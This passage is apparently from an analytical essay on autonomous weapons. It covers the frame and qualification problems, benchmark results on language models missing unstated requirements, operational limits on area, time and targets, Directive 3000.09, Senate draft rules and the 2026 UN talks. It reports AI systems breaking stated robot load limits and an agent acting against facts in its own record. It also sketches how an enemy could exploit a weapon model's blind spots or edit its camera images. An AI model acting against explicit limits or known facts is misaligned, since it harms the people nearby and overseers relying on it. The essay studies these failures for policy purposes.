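Some effects of a strike are legal rather than physical. Suppose the missile wrecks the radar and leaves two of its crew unconscious. Before the strike they were lawful targets, but now their injuries protect them. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, this protection lasts only as long as they abstain from hostile acts and don't try to escape. Leaving escape aside, a designer could write this as another causal relationship:

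incapacitated causes protected if ¬hostile-act

Nobody can act between the injury and the protection, so the protection is an indirect effect in Thielscher's sense. No camera can detect this protection directly. If the aircraft checks whether it is permitted to attack only before launching the first missile, it could launch a second at people whom the first has made unlawful targets. Checking again after each strike solves this only if the aircraft can tell when people are incapacitated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that attackers who can't recognize incapacitation must limit their attacks to enemies who are clearly still able to fight.

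The first strike changes the proportionality assessment as well. Once the radar is destroyed, hitting it again offers little or no military advantage, so even slight civilian harm could be excessive. Earlier damage can also increase the weight of later damage. Gillard gives the example of an attack on water-treatment facilities when previous attacks have already hit some of them.

Two autonomous weapons can each follow their rules and together cause harm that neither predicted. Suppose a clinic has two power lines, and two aircraft find radars beside different ones. Each aircraft predicts that its strike will cut one line and that the clinic will keep its power through the other. If both fire at the same moment, the clinic loses both lines, although each prediction would have been right if only one aircraft had fired.

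### Predicting harm and weighing it

Even if the program has every relevant fact and correctly predicts that two patients will die, that prediction does not settle whether two deaths would be excessive. Gillard treats this as a separate step, in which the attacker gives the harm a weight and compares it with the expected military advantage. The attacker has to make this comparison without a common unit for harm and advantage.

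Neither the treaty nor military manuals explain how to interpret "excessive", though the manuals give easy examples. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, but bombing an ammunition depot next to a field where one farmer is plowing would not. Between such cases, commanders have what the ICRC's commentary on the protocol calls "a fairly broad margin of judgment."

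Courts have done little to narrow that margin. In 2013, trial judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the destruction of the Old Bridge in Mostar was disproportionate. The Bosnian army needed the bridge for combat, but civilians relied on it for food and medicine. The appeals judges overturned the finding in 2017 because they held that destroying a military objective could not be the crime in question. They did not state whether the trial judges had been wrong about proportionality, so that question remained unsettled more than 20 years after the bridge fell, even though its uses were well established.

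The German federal prosecutor made a different kind of judgment in 2010 about an airstrike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The prosecutor decided that even if the attackers should have expected to kill several dozen civilians, those deaths would not have been out of proportion to destroying the fuel and disrupting the local Taliban command. Better predictions would have helped establish what the attackers should have expected, but not how many deaths the military advantage could justify.

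A commander can avoid leaving this judgment to a machine by setting a limit on expected civilian casualties beforehand. NATO set the limit at zero for its air campaign in Libya, which was stricter than the law required. A program can easily compare a predicted number with a limit, but any limit above zero depends on how much the commander expects to gain. Suppose the commander accepts up to two deaths because the radar threatens a rescue flight that evening. If the flight is canceled while the aircraft is still searching, the predicted harm remains within the limit, but most of the reason for accepting that harm is gone.

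## Whether learned models avoid the two problems

Designers of learned systems train a model instead of writing down what every action requires or changes. They adjust millions or billions of numbers in a program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. A language model can answer that a car with a potato in its tailpipe may not start, although no programmer gave it a rule about tailpipes. If models can learn exceptions this way, perhaps a weapon's designer doesn't need to list them.

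### The case for learning

Roboticists have turned to learning partly because nobody can list everything a robot's rules would have to cover. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, describes the common-sense constraints on a robot that works among people as "innumerable". Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list them all and call for methods that learn them from data. Their examples include not leaving a blanket on a space heater and not handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old.

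The same argument applies to indirect effects. A model trained on many videos of falling cups may predict a spill without a causal law about cups and coffee. Learning also offers a way around the broad frame problem, which defeated Dennett's second robot. A typical neural network does a limited amount of computation for each word or movement it produces and doesn't work through the implications of an action one by one, so it is less likely to get stuck on them.

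In 2015, Klincewicz allowed that the frame problem might arise only for computers that apply rules of inference to symbols, and that networks working by statistical association might not have it in the same form. He saw more promise in hybrid systems. In one design, which borrows from a theory of human consciousness, many networks work in parallel to sort incoming information by its relevance to the current goal, and a symbolic program draws conclusions from the results. In the radar strike, the networks would pick out the aid convoy and the clinic's power line, and a program like Thielscher's would work out the consequences.

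Klincewicz called sophisticated programs of the associative kind a "promissory note", and he did not explicitly consider machine learning as a solution. He expected a working system to need a large number of search algorithms, each designed for one type of situation. That prediction now looks wrong, because a single language model can handle a great variety of subjects. He also expected the software to be enormously complex, which has proved more accurate.

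### Different rules that fit the same examples

Nobody has to list the exceptions for a learned model, but it can still have the wrong ones. Schieman worries that if a model is trained on lawful attacks, its rule for sparing civilians could have exceptions that nobody chose or knows about.

Suppose a designer trains a model on 10,000 lawful decisions about enemy soldiers, and every soldier who surrendered was standing with both hands up. The rule "spare soldiers who surrender" fits all the examples, but so does "spare soldiers who stand with both hands up". The two rules lead to different decisions only in cases missing from the examples, such as a soldier with a broken arm who lies in a ditch and raises the other hand. Both rules would get a perfect score on a test that used more examples from the same collection. A lawyer could read a rule written in defeasible logic and object to it, but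 can't read the rule in a trained network because it is spread across the network's numbers.

Learned models therefore still have this difficulty, which shows up as errors in unfamiliar situations, as Schieman expected. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a more recent survey, reports that language models often stick to learned patterns after the context has changed.

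Designers can add unusual examples to the training data, but these are hard to get. Sinha and colleagues note that roboticists mostly collect demonstrations of success, but may need examples of failure to teach a robot how to behave in danger. Collecting those can put people at risk. Nobody can repeat a real surrender under fire a thousand times to collect data. Simulated surrenders are easier to produce, but somebody has to decide which kinds to simulate and may overlook cases like the man in the ditch.

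### Following a state through 19 actions

Researchers have also tested language models on the sort of problem that logicians designed their programs to solve. In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) described a starting state and a sequence of up to 19 actions, then asked about the result. The problems came from eight standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and moving crates by truck.

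Some questions included properties that change only indirectly. For example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block can therefore make the block below it stable, although the description of lifting doesn't mention stability.

GPT-4o scored between 67 and 88 percent without these additions on questions that required listing an object's properties, the whole state or the effects of an action. When the additions were included, it answered none of these questions correctly, and o1-preview, a 2024 model OpenAI had optimized for reasoning, scored 18.4 percent. Both models did better on true-or-false questions, averaging between 57 and 86 percent, but guessing would score about 50 percent. The samples were also very small, with at most seven questions in each category at each length.

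GPT-4o often left out the new properties even though the description defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the original domains, which are public, and repeated the effects it had learned. If they are right, it applied the familiar rule without the added clause, much as Schieman feared.

*ProRAC*, from November 2025, makes a language model work more like a logician's program. It has three steps:

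1. The model extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from the text.
2. It takes the actions one at a time. For each, a separate request asks the model whether the preconditions hold and what the complete next state is.
3. The model compares the question with the final state.

The study used three sets of test problems. TRAC has only toy blocks and sequences of at most five actions, ActionReasoningBench has longer sequences, and ACPBench adds domains such as ferries and planetary rovers. The table gives simple averages of the published scores, first for the model alone and then with the three steps. For ACPBench, the table covers only the true-or-false questions.

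| Model (all from 2024) | TRAC | ActionReasoningBench | ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% → 100% | 80% → 92% | 90% → 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% → 100% | 73% → 75% | 88% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% → 100% | 81% → 93% | 95% → 91% |

Writing out every state helped the two larger models with long sequences, but not in every domain. In one where a robot moves around a grid and the description lists every connection between locations, GPT-4o's score for tracking the whole state fell from 80 to 53 percent, perhaps because the model had to copy so much detail at each step. These scores are not comparable with the 2024 ones because the ProRAC team found wrong answers in ActionReasoningBench's answer key and corrected those they noticed.

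*ProRAC* relates the models' mistakes to the classic problems:

| Problem | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| Frame | The model changes an object that the action didn't affect, or fails to update one that it did |
| Ramification | The model moves a block to the table but doesn't register that the block underneath is now clear |
| Qualification | The model misses that the stated preconditions hold, or adds preconditions of its own |

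The tests labeled "qualification" measure how well a model uses a complete list of preconditions and effects. The researchers put the whole list in the instructions, so the models never had to find an item that was missing. The label overstates what the tests measure, because the qualification problem is that no complete list is available in the real world.

### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

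In February 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time. The question is a small instance of the qualification problem because the car's presence is an unstated precondition.

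A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason, such as a general preference for driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. For example, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. A model that takes the requirement into account should change its answer. They tested ten models, in the versions available in July 2026:

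| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Acts as if it applied when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed. Companies have since released stronger models, but the best of those tested were already close to people. They did much better than one would expect if learning did nothing to solve the qualification problem. The remaining mistakes were concentrated in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

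Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose internal probabilities they could measure. Six preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The need for the car made driving more likely at every distance, but it was only one factor among several, when it should have decided the answer. A weapon that treated surrender this way might spare a surrendering private but fire at a surrendering general because the general is a more valuable target.

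Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before it answered left the first score almost unchanged and made the model apply absent requirements about 5 percentage points more often. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction in the main analysis gave a clear improvement, and it was small. Longer instructions can also make answers worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a ten-line prompt that produced the right answer to the car wash question every time. Inside a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in products, the same method succeeded between 0 and 30 percent of the time. Rules of engagement, an operation order and mission rules could easily run to more than 60 lines.

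Some of these failures may not come from missing knowledge. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of two models could detect, with 88 and 94.5 percent accuracy, whether a hidden requirement applied. Copying activity from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that didn't moved one model strongly toward the right answer but barely affected the other. The classifiers could have been detecting other differences in wording, because the paired questions came from an older collection, and in an audit of 100 of its pairs, only four differed by a minimal edit. If the finding holds, teaching a weapon's model more facts about surrender would not ensure that it acts on them.

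### Unstated hazards for robots and software agents

Robots and software agents have to notice hazards while doing other tasks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from hospital reports of injuries. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to choose the most likely injury from four options. In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 percent on this task.

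The models did worse when the question was about an action. The best scores were 74 percent for judging how an action would change the danger and 66 percent for judging how severe any resulting injury was likely to be. When the models had to recognize hazards in video, accuracy also fell, by 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. A weapon would need both skills, since it has to use camera images to predict what its strike will do.

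Models didn't always follow even explicit rules. The researchers gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Models trained further on such limits did better than all of these. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test that involves people close to a robot. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google also introduced a test of whether a model can refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when uncertain. An aircraft that has lost contact with its operator could do the first two but couldn't ask for help.

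In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested software agents on simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never mentions. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but some of the files have no backup, which the agent can discover only by checking. In February 2026, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made the test harder by discarding scenarios that all the leading models passed, so the score doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. The results do show that models of that period often acted without looking for facts they could have found.

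An agent can also act against a relevant fact in its own record. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave an agent a history in which a file's status had changed. The agent moved the file in 4 cases when the file had become locked and in 37 when it had become unlocked. The researchers then kept each history the same but replaced the model's reasoning with what it had written for the other version. The agent now moved the locked file in 39 cases and the unlocked one in 4. Its action depended far more on its written reasoning than on the record. Similarly, a weapon could correctly log that a soldier has surrendered and still fire if its reasoning treated him as a fighter.

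The newest models have been tested on physical robots. *LEASH* (November 2026) studies the safety of letting GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and others control a robot arm. The researchers left GPT-6 Luna out of the physical trials because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary tests and might have hurt the operators.

### Driverless cars and average safety

Driverless cars, which rely heavily on learned models, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. No engineer could list everything they meet on the road. Yet Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. This is strong evidence that a machine can act acceptably in the open world without a complete list of exceptions.

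Driverless cars have also failed in the way we would expect from the qualification problem. In August 2023, a car from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, drove into a construction area in San Francisco and got stuck in wet concrete. No injuries were reported, so a count of injury crashes would not include this failure.

An average record is a good guide for passengers because future road conditions will be much like past ones. Construction crews place cones to protect themselves, not to confuse Waymo's software, but an enemy in war has good reason to study a weapon's software and look for situations that will confuse it. Suppose a weapon identifies targets correctly except when it meets one unusual combination of clothing and equipment, which comes up by chance in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Its recorded accuracy will be 99.9 percent. If the enemy discovers the combination and arranges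 for it to occur in half of all encounters, accuracy will fall to 50 percent without any change to the weapon.

The enemy only needs to know that the trick works, not why. If a thousand weapons run the same model, the trick will probably work on all of them, whereas a disguise that fools one soldier may not fool the next. Attackers can also interfere with what a machine perceives. Sinha and colleagues give the example of someone editing warning signs out of a robot's camera images so that it enters a dangerous area.

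Deliberate tests can find some of these weaknesses before an enemy does, and designers can improve the model by training it on them, but the enemy will look for weaknesses the tests missed. Waymo's record also came from many millions of miles of ordinary driving, during which the company could observe mistakes and stop the service. A military has no comparable source of routine experience in battle, and it may first learn that an enemy has found an exception when its weapon strikes the wrong people.

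## Limiting where, when and at what a weapon may act

A commander who can't list everything that might go wrong can still reduce the risk by limiting where and when the weapon may act. The order to destroy the truck-mounted radar does this by keeping the aircraft inside a marked area for two hours. A smaller area or a shorter window would further reduce the chance of something the order doesn't mention, such as a convoy, a surrender or a broken water pump.

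A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose that circumstances which should stop a strike, but which nobody has written into the order, arise at random at an average rate of λ per square kilometer per hour. The chance that at least one arises in an area of A square kilometers during T hours is:

p = 1 − e^(−λAT)

If λ is 0.001, an order covering 100 square kilometers for two hours has an 18 percent chance of encountering at least one such circumstance. For an order covering 25 square kilometers for one hour, the chance is 2.5 percent, even though the commander hasn't added any conditions to the list.

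Nobody can measure how often unforeseen things happen, so the percentages are only illustrations. The comparison between the two orders is more reliable because, as long as the chance is small, cutting the area to a quarter and the time to half reduces it to about an eighth, whatever λ is. The model fails against an enemy who can deliberately bring a known exception into whatever area the commander has marked. Smaller limits also have a drawback, because the truck is less likely to be inside them.

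### What each limit removes

Area and time are two of six common limits. They differ in which qualifications and which indirect effects they remove.

| Limit | Qualifications it removes | Indirect effects it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Those tied to other places, such as a hospital across the boundary | Blast damage well outside the boundary | People who walk in, and a power line that feeds a clinic elsewhere |
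| Time window | Changes after the window closes, such as tomorrow's convoy | Harm that depends on the hour, such as injuries at a school that is closed at night | Changes during the window, and illness weeks later |
| Target type | Exceptions that apply only to other targets, such as the surrender of soldiers on foot | The effects of hitting other things, such as fuel depots | Look-alikes, decoys, and people in or near the target |
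| Number of engagements | Repeats of the same mistake | Damage that builds up from strike to strike | The first mistake, and strikes by other weapons |
| Testing in realistic conditions | Obstacles that appear in the tests and that engineers then fix | Physical effects that engineers can observe on a range and reduce | Whatever the testers didn't stage, and effects on a real town |
| Stopping or asking when unsure | Cases that the weapon registers as doubtful | Effects that the person it asks knows about | Confident mistakes, and doubts that arise when nobody can answer |

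Limits on area and time work better against qualifications than against indirect effects. The clinic on the radar's power line can be outside the boundary, and illness from untreated water can appear long after the permitted time ends. A small area helps with such effects mainly because people can investigate it beforehand. An electricity company could trace every power line in 25 square kilometers before the mission, and the commander could then redraw the area to leave out the line that supplies the clinic.

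A limit on target type can use a feature the weapon can easily measure. A military radar, for example, transmits a distinctive signal, and few civilian objects emit anything like it. But the crew could switch off the radar or put a decoy transmitter in a hospital yard. Limiting the weapon to objects also leaves some questions about people unresolved, since someone in a targeted truck may be holding a white flag.

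Limiting the number of engagements matters because a weapon whose rules lack an exception, such as one for surrender, will repeat its mistake without detecting it. If it may attack only once, a person can check the result before another strike. The limit has to cover the whole force, because a thousand aircraft with the same flaw and one missile each can still make the mistake a thousand times.

Testing gives evidence about whether the short list is good enough within the other limits, but it doesn't narrow the situation itself. The tests have to resemble the place where the weapon will operate, because passing every trial in a desert is little evidence of how a weapon will behave in a village.

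### Open sea and a crowded city

The American Mind proposes matching the weapons control status (hold, tight or free) to the surroundings, which implies that commanders can loosen the rules where targets are easy to tell apart. A weapon over open sea could then have more freedom than the same weapon over a city.

Where a weapon operates affects what share of its identifications are wrong, even if its software is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose a weapon recognizes 95 percent of real targets and mistakes 1 in every 1,000 civilian objects for a target. At sea, it meets two enemy warships and ten civilian vessels. On average, it will identify 1.9 warships and 0.01 civilian vessels as targets, so about 1 in 190 of its identifications will be wrong. In a city, it meets five military trucks and 20,000 civilian vehicles. On average, it will identify 4.75 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles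 as targets, so about four in five identifications will be wrong. In practice, the software would probably be less accurate in the city than at sea.

These figures support a narrower conclusion than the argument's. In the city, most of the weapon's positive identifications would be wrong, so even "tight" would be too permissive and only "hold" would be acceptable. At sea, the low error rate supports "tight" but not "free", which would let the weapon fire at any of the ten civilian vessels that it hadn't identified as friendly.

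The weakness of such limits is that someone must first judge what kind of environment the weapon is in. The assumption that there is little to confuse on the open sea is another default whose exceptions nobody has fully listed. The *Vincennes* was on open water, but under a route used by airliners, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. A stretch of ocean may also be empty in January and full of fishing boats in March.

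This judgment is still easier than the one it replaces, because a person can make it once, before launch, with maps, shipping reports and several hours to think, while the weapon would otherwise have to judge every vessel in seconds. The advantage disappears if the weapon classifies its own surroundings, since a weapon that mistakes a fishing ground for empty sea would then also operate under looser rules. If the marked area for the radar strike is mostly fields but includes a village, the commander should choose a status that is safe for the village or exclude the village from the area.

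### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already relies on such limits. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions." A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement."

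The directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of engagements. It limits the weapon to what its commander intends, so an order to search a province for a week could satisfy this requirement as well as an order to search a valley for two hours. The law of war and the rules of engagement might still rule out the longer search. The duty to stop or ask also depends on the weapon detecting that it has gone outside its limits, so an aircraft that misreads its own position may continue with no sign of trouble.

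The testing requirements are more demanding. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior," and the armed services must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. These rules leave the list of exceptions open and provide ways to extend it.

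Similarly, the directive's definition of "failure" lists causes such as software errors, jamming and decoys, then ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which is close to McCarthy's "unless something prevents it." Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", though under the definition this doesn't mean "never engaging targets". An unintended engagement can include unacceptable harm to civilians around a lawful target, so the duty also covers some indirect effects.

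Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. They need a new review if their software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Some narrow uses are exempt. For example, a weapon that protects a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack needs no senior review if it engages only equipment and an operator supervises it and can intervene. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons.

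Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The president's June 2026 memorandum required a new version of the directive by early September. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 25, 2023 version with no changes. It is unclear whether the department had finished revising it by December.

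### When nobody can answer

If an enemy jams the radio link, a weapon cannot ask a person what to do. Most of today's unmanned systems crash or drift off course without that link, according to CSIS. An autonomous weapon can keep operating, so its order must specify what it may do when it receives no reply.

Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact could not start selecting targets that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications and mentions them only as one cause of failure. The general duty to stop or ask an operator still applies, but a weapon whose communications are jammed cannot ask, so it can only stop. If it detects no problem, it may continue.

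Permission to strike is a fluent, and the designer chooses whether it persists by default. If it does, it stays in force until someone revokes it, and the aircraft can still fire if the operator's order to stop never arrives. The designer could instead make permission expire unless the operator renews it, for instance every ten minutes. Regular renewal also makes it possible to tell whether the operator has nothing to report or a message has failed to get through.

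Suppose the link fails after 30 minutes and the aircraft finds the truck ten minutes later. In the meantime, aid workers in unmarked trucks may have stopped beside the radar. The operator would know this, but the aid workers would look like the radar's crew on the aircraft's camera.

| | Nothing has changed | The aid workers have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft holds fire | The radar survives and remains a threat | The radar survives, and so do the aid workers |
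| The aircraft continues | The strike destroys the radar | The strike destroys the radar and kills the aid workers |

Let p be the chance that the operator, if the aircraft could ask, would forbid the strike. Let H be the cost of a wrongful strike and L the cost of wrongly leaving the radar alone. Continuing has the lower expected cost only if:

p < L / (L + H)

If killing the aid workers is 50 times as bad as leaving the radar alone for a day, the threshold is just under 2 percent. Suppose p starts at zero when the link fails and rises by 1 percentage point every ten minutes. The aircraft should then hold fire once the link has been down for about 20 minutes. People have to set H and L by moral and military judgment, and a low p doesn't make a strike lawful. Jamming is a reason to raise p, because it suggests that the enemy has noticed the aircraft and may have moved people or set up decoys.

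For the radar strike, holding fire is the better default because the commander can usually send another aircraft but can't undo any deaths the strike causes. If the radar threatens a rescue flight that evening, L is larger, but the commander knew about the flight before launch and could have written an exception for it. The case for holding fire is weaker for a system that defends a crewed ship against missiles, since waiting puts the crew at risk.

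The objection to holding fire is that it rewards jamming. If every aircraft turns back when it loses contact, a jammer can protect the radar as well as a missile battery could. CSIS treats dependence on the communications link as the critical weakness of today's drones, and removing that dependence is one of the main military reasons for autonomy. A commander who always chooses to hold fire when contact is lost gives up much of the benefit of autonomy.

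One compromise is to write a second, tighter set of limits for when the aircraft loses contact. For example, it might strike only within 15 minutes of the last renewal, only while the radar is transmitting, and only in a part of the area that has no roads or buildings and that someone checked that morning. The enemy then gains less from jamming, and the aircraft acts alone only where it is unlikely to meet an exception. However, someone must still check that part of the area, and the truck may be somewhere else.

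Jamming can also weaken the limits themselves. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation may not be able to tell whether the truck is inside the area. It should then treat a target near the boundary as outside. The time window is less vulnerable to jamming because the aircraft carries its own clock.

Holding fire is also an action, with its own qualifications and indirect effects. An aircraft that can't find its way home may come down in a village while still carrying a live warhead. An order to hold fire therefore needs to specify where the aircraft should go, what it should do if it can't get there, and where it should steer a missile already in flight.

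### The Senate committee's provisions

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. The rules would write the directive's review process into law and add detail to its requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

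Under the draft, weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them,
- include ways to intervene or end an engagement,
- have fail-safes that enable manual control,
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data,
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The provisions on supervision and manual control depend on a link that works, or at least comes back. They don't cover what a weapon should do while its link is jammed. The records may be more useful for the two problems. If an aircraft fires at a surrendering soldier, investigators could learn from its records that its rule counted only raised hands as surrender.

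The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses can reveal an exception before anyone dies from it. If an operator stops a strike after seeing that a supposed rifle is a mop, designers of other weapons could learn from the report. But the repository would miss errors that nobody noticed, and enemies could still invent tricks that it doesn't include.

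Testing would fall to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. The Arms Control Association points out that this office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Realistic tests against an inventive opponent are expensive, so the cut could matter more than the wording of the requirement. The draft also bans the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban rules out a whole class of action instead of listing the conditions under which it would be allowed.

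### The UN talks and the 2026 conference

Governments have discussed similar limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. In its 2023 report, the convention's group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Drafts the group discussed later contained similar limits. "Scale" can include the number of engagements, for which Directive 3000.09 has no separate requirement.

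The ICRC has asked for stricter limits since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would restrict the rest, for example to objects that are military by nature and to situations where no civilians are present. The last restriction would address the difference between sea and city by keeping autonomous weapons out of cities altogether. It would also remove many of the difficult exceptions, including most of those for people who surrender or are wounded. But a commander would still have to establish that no civilians are present, and damage to a power line can harm people far away.

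The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that countries agreed on the final morning to keep talking until 2028, when the experts will report back. They are to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, but the decision does not settle whether it will be binding.

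The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block its decisions. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates kept talking informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

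Other governments wanted more. France called for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria were among the countries that wanted rules, but they softened their positions in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. The ICRC, supported by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo, had asked for binding rules within a year and regretted the outcome.

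A binding treaty could oblige every member to set limits on area, time and targets, and would give other states grounds to object if a member didn't. It could hardly specify exact limits, because two hours may be too long beside a village road and needlessly short in an empty desert. Its drafters would probably have to use a word like "appropriate", as the Pentagon did, and commanders would still have to decide what that word requires in each operation. A flat ban on targeting people would leave much less to interpretation, which may be one reason it is harder to agree on.

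Armed forces are making plans before the experts have reported. The Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.
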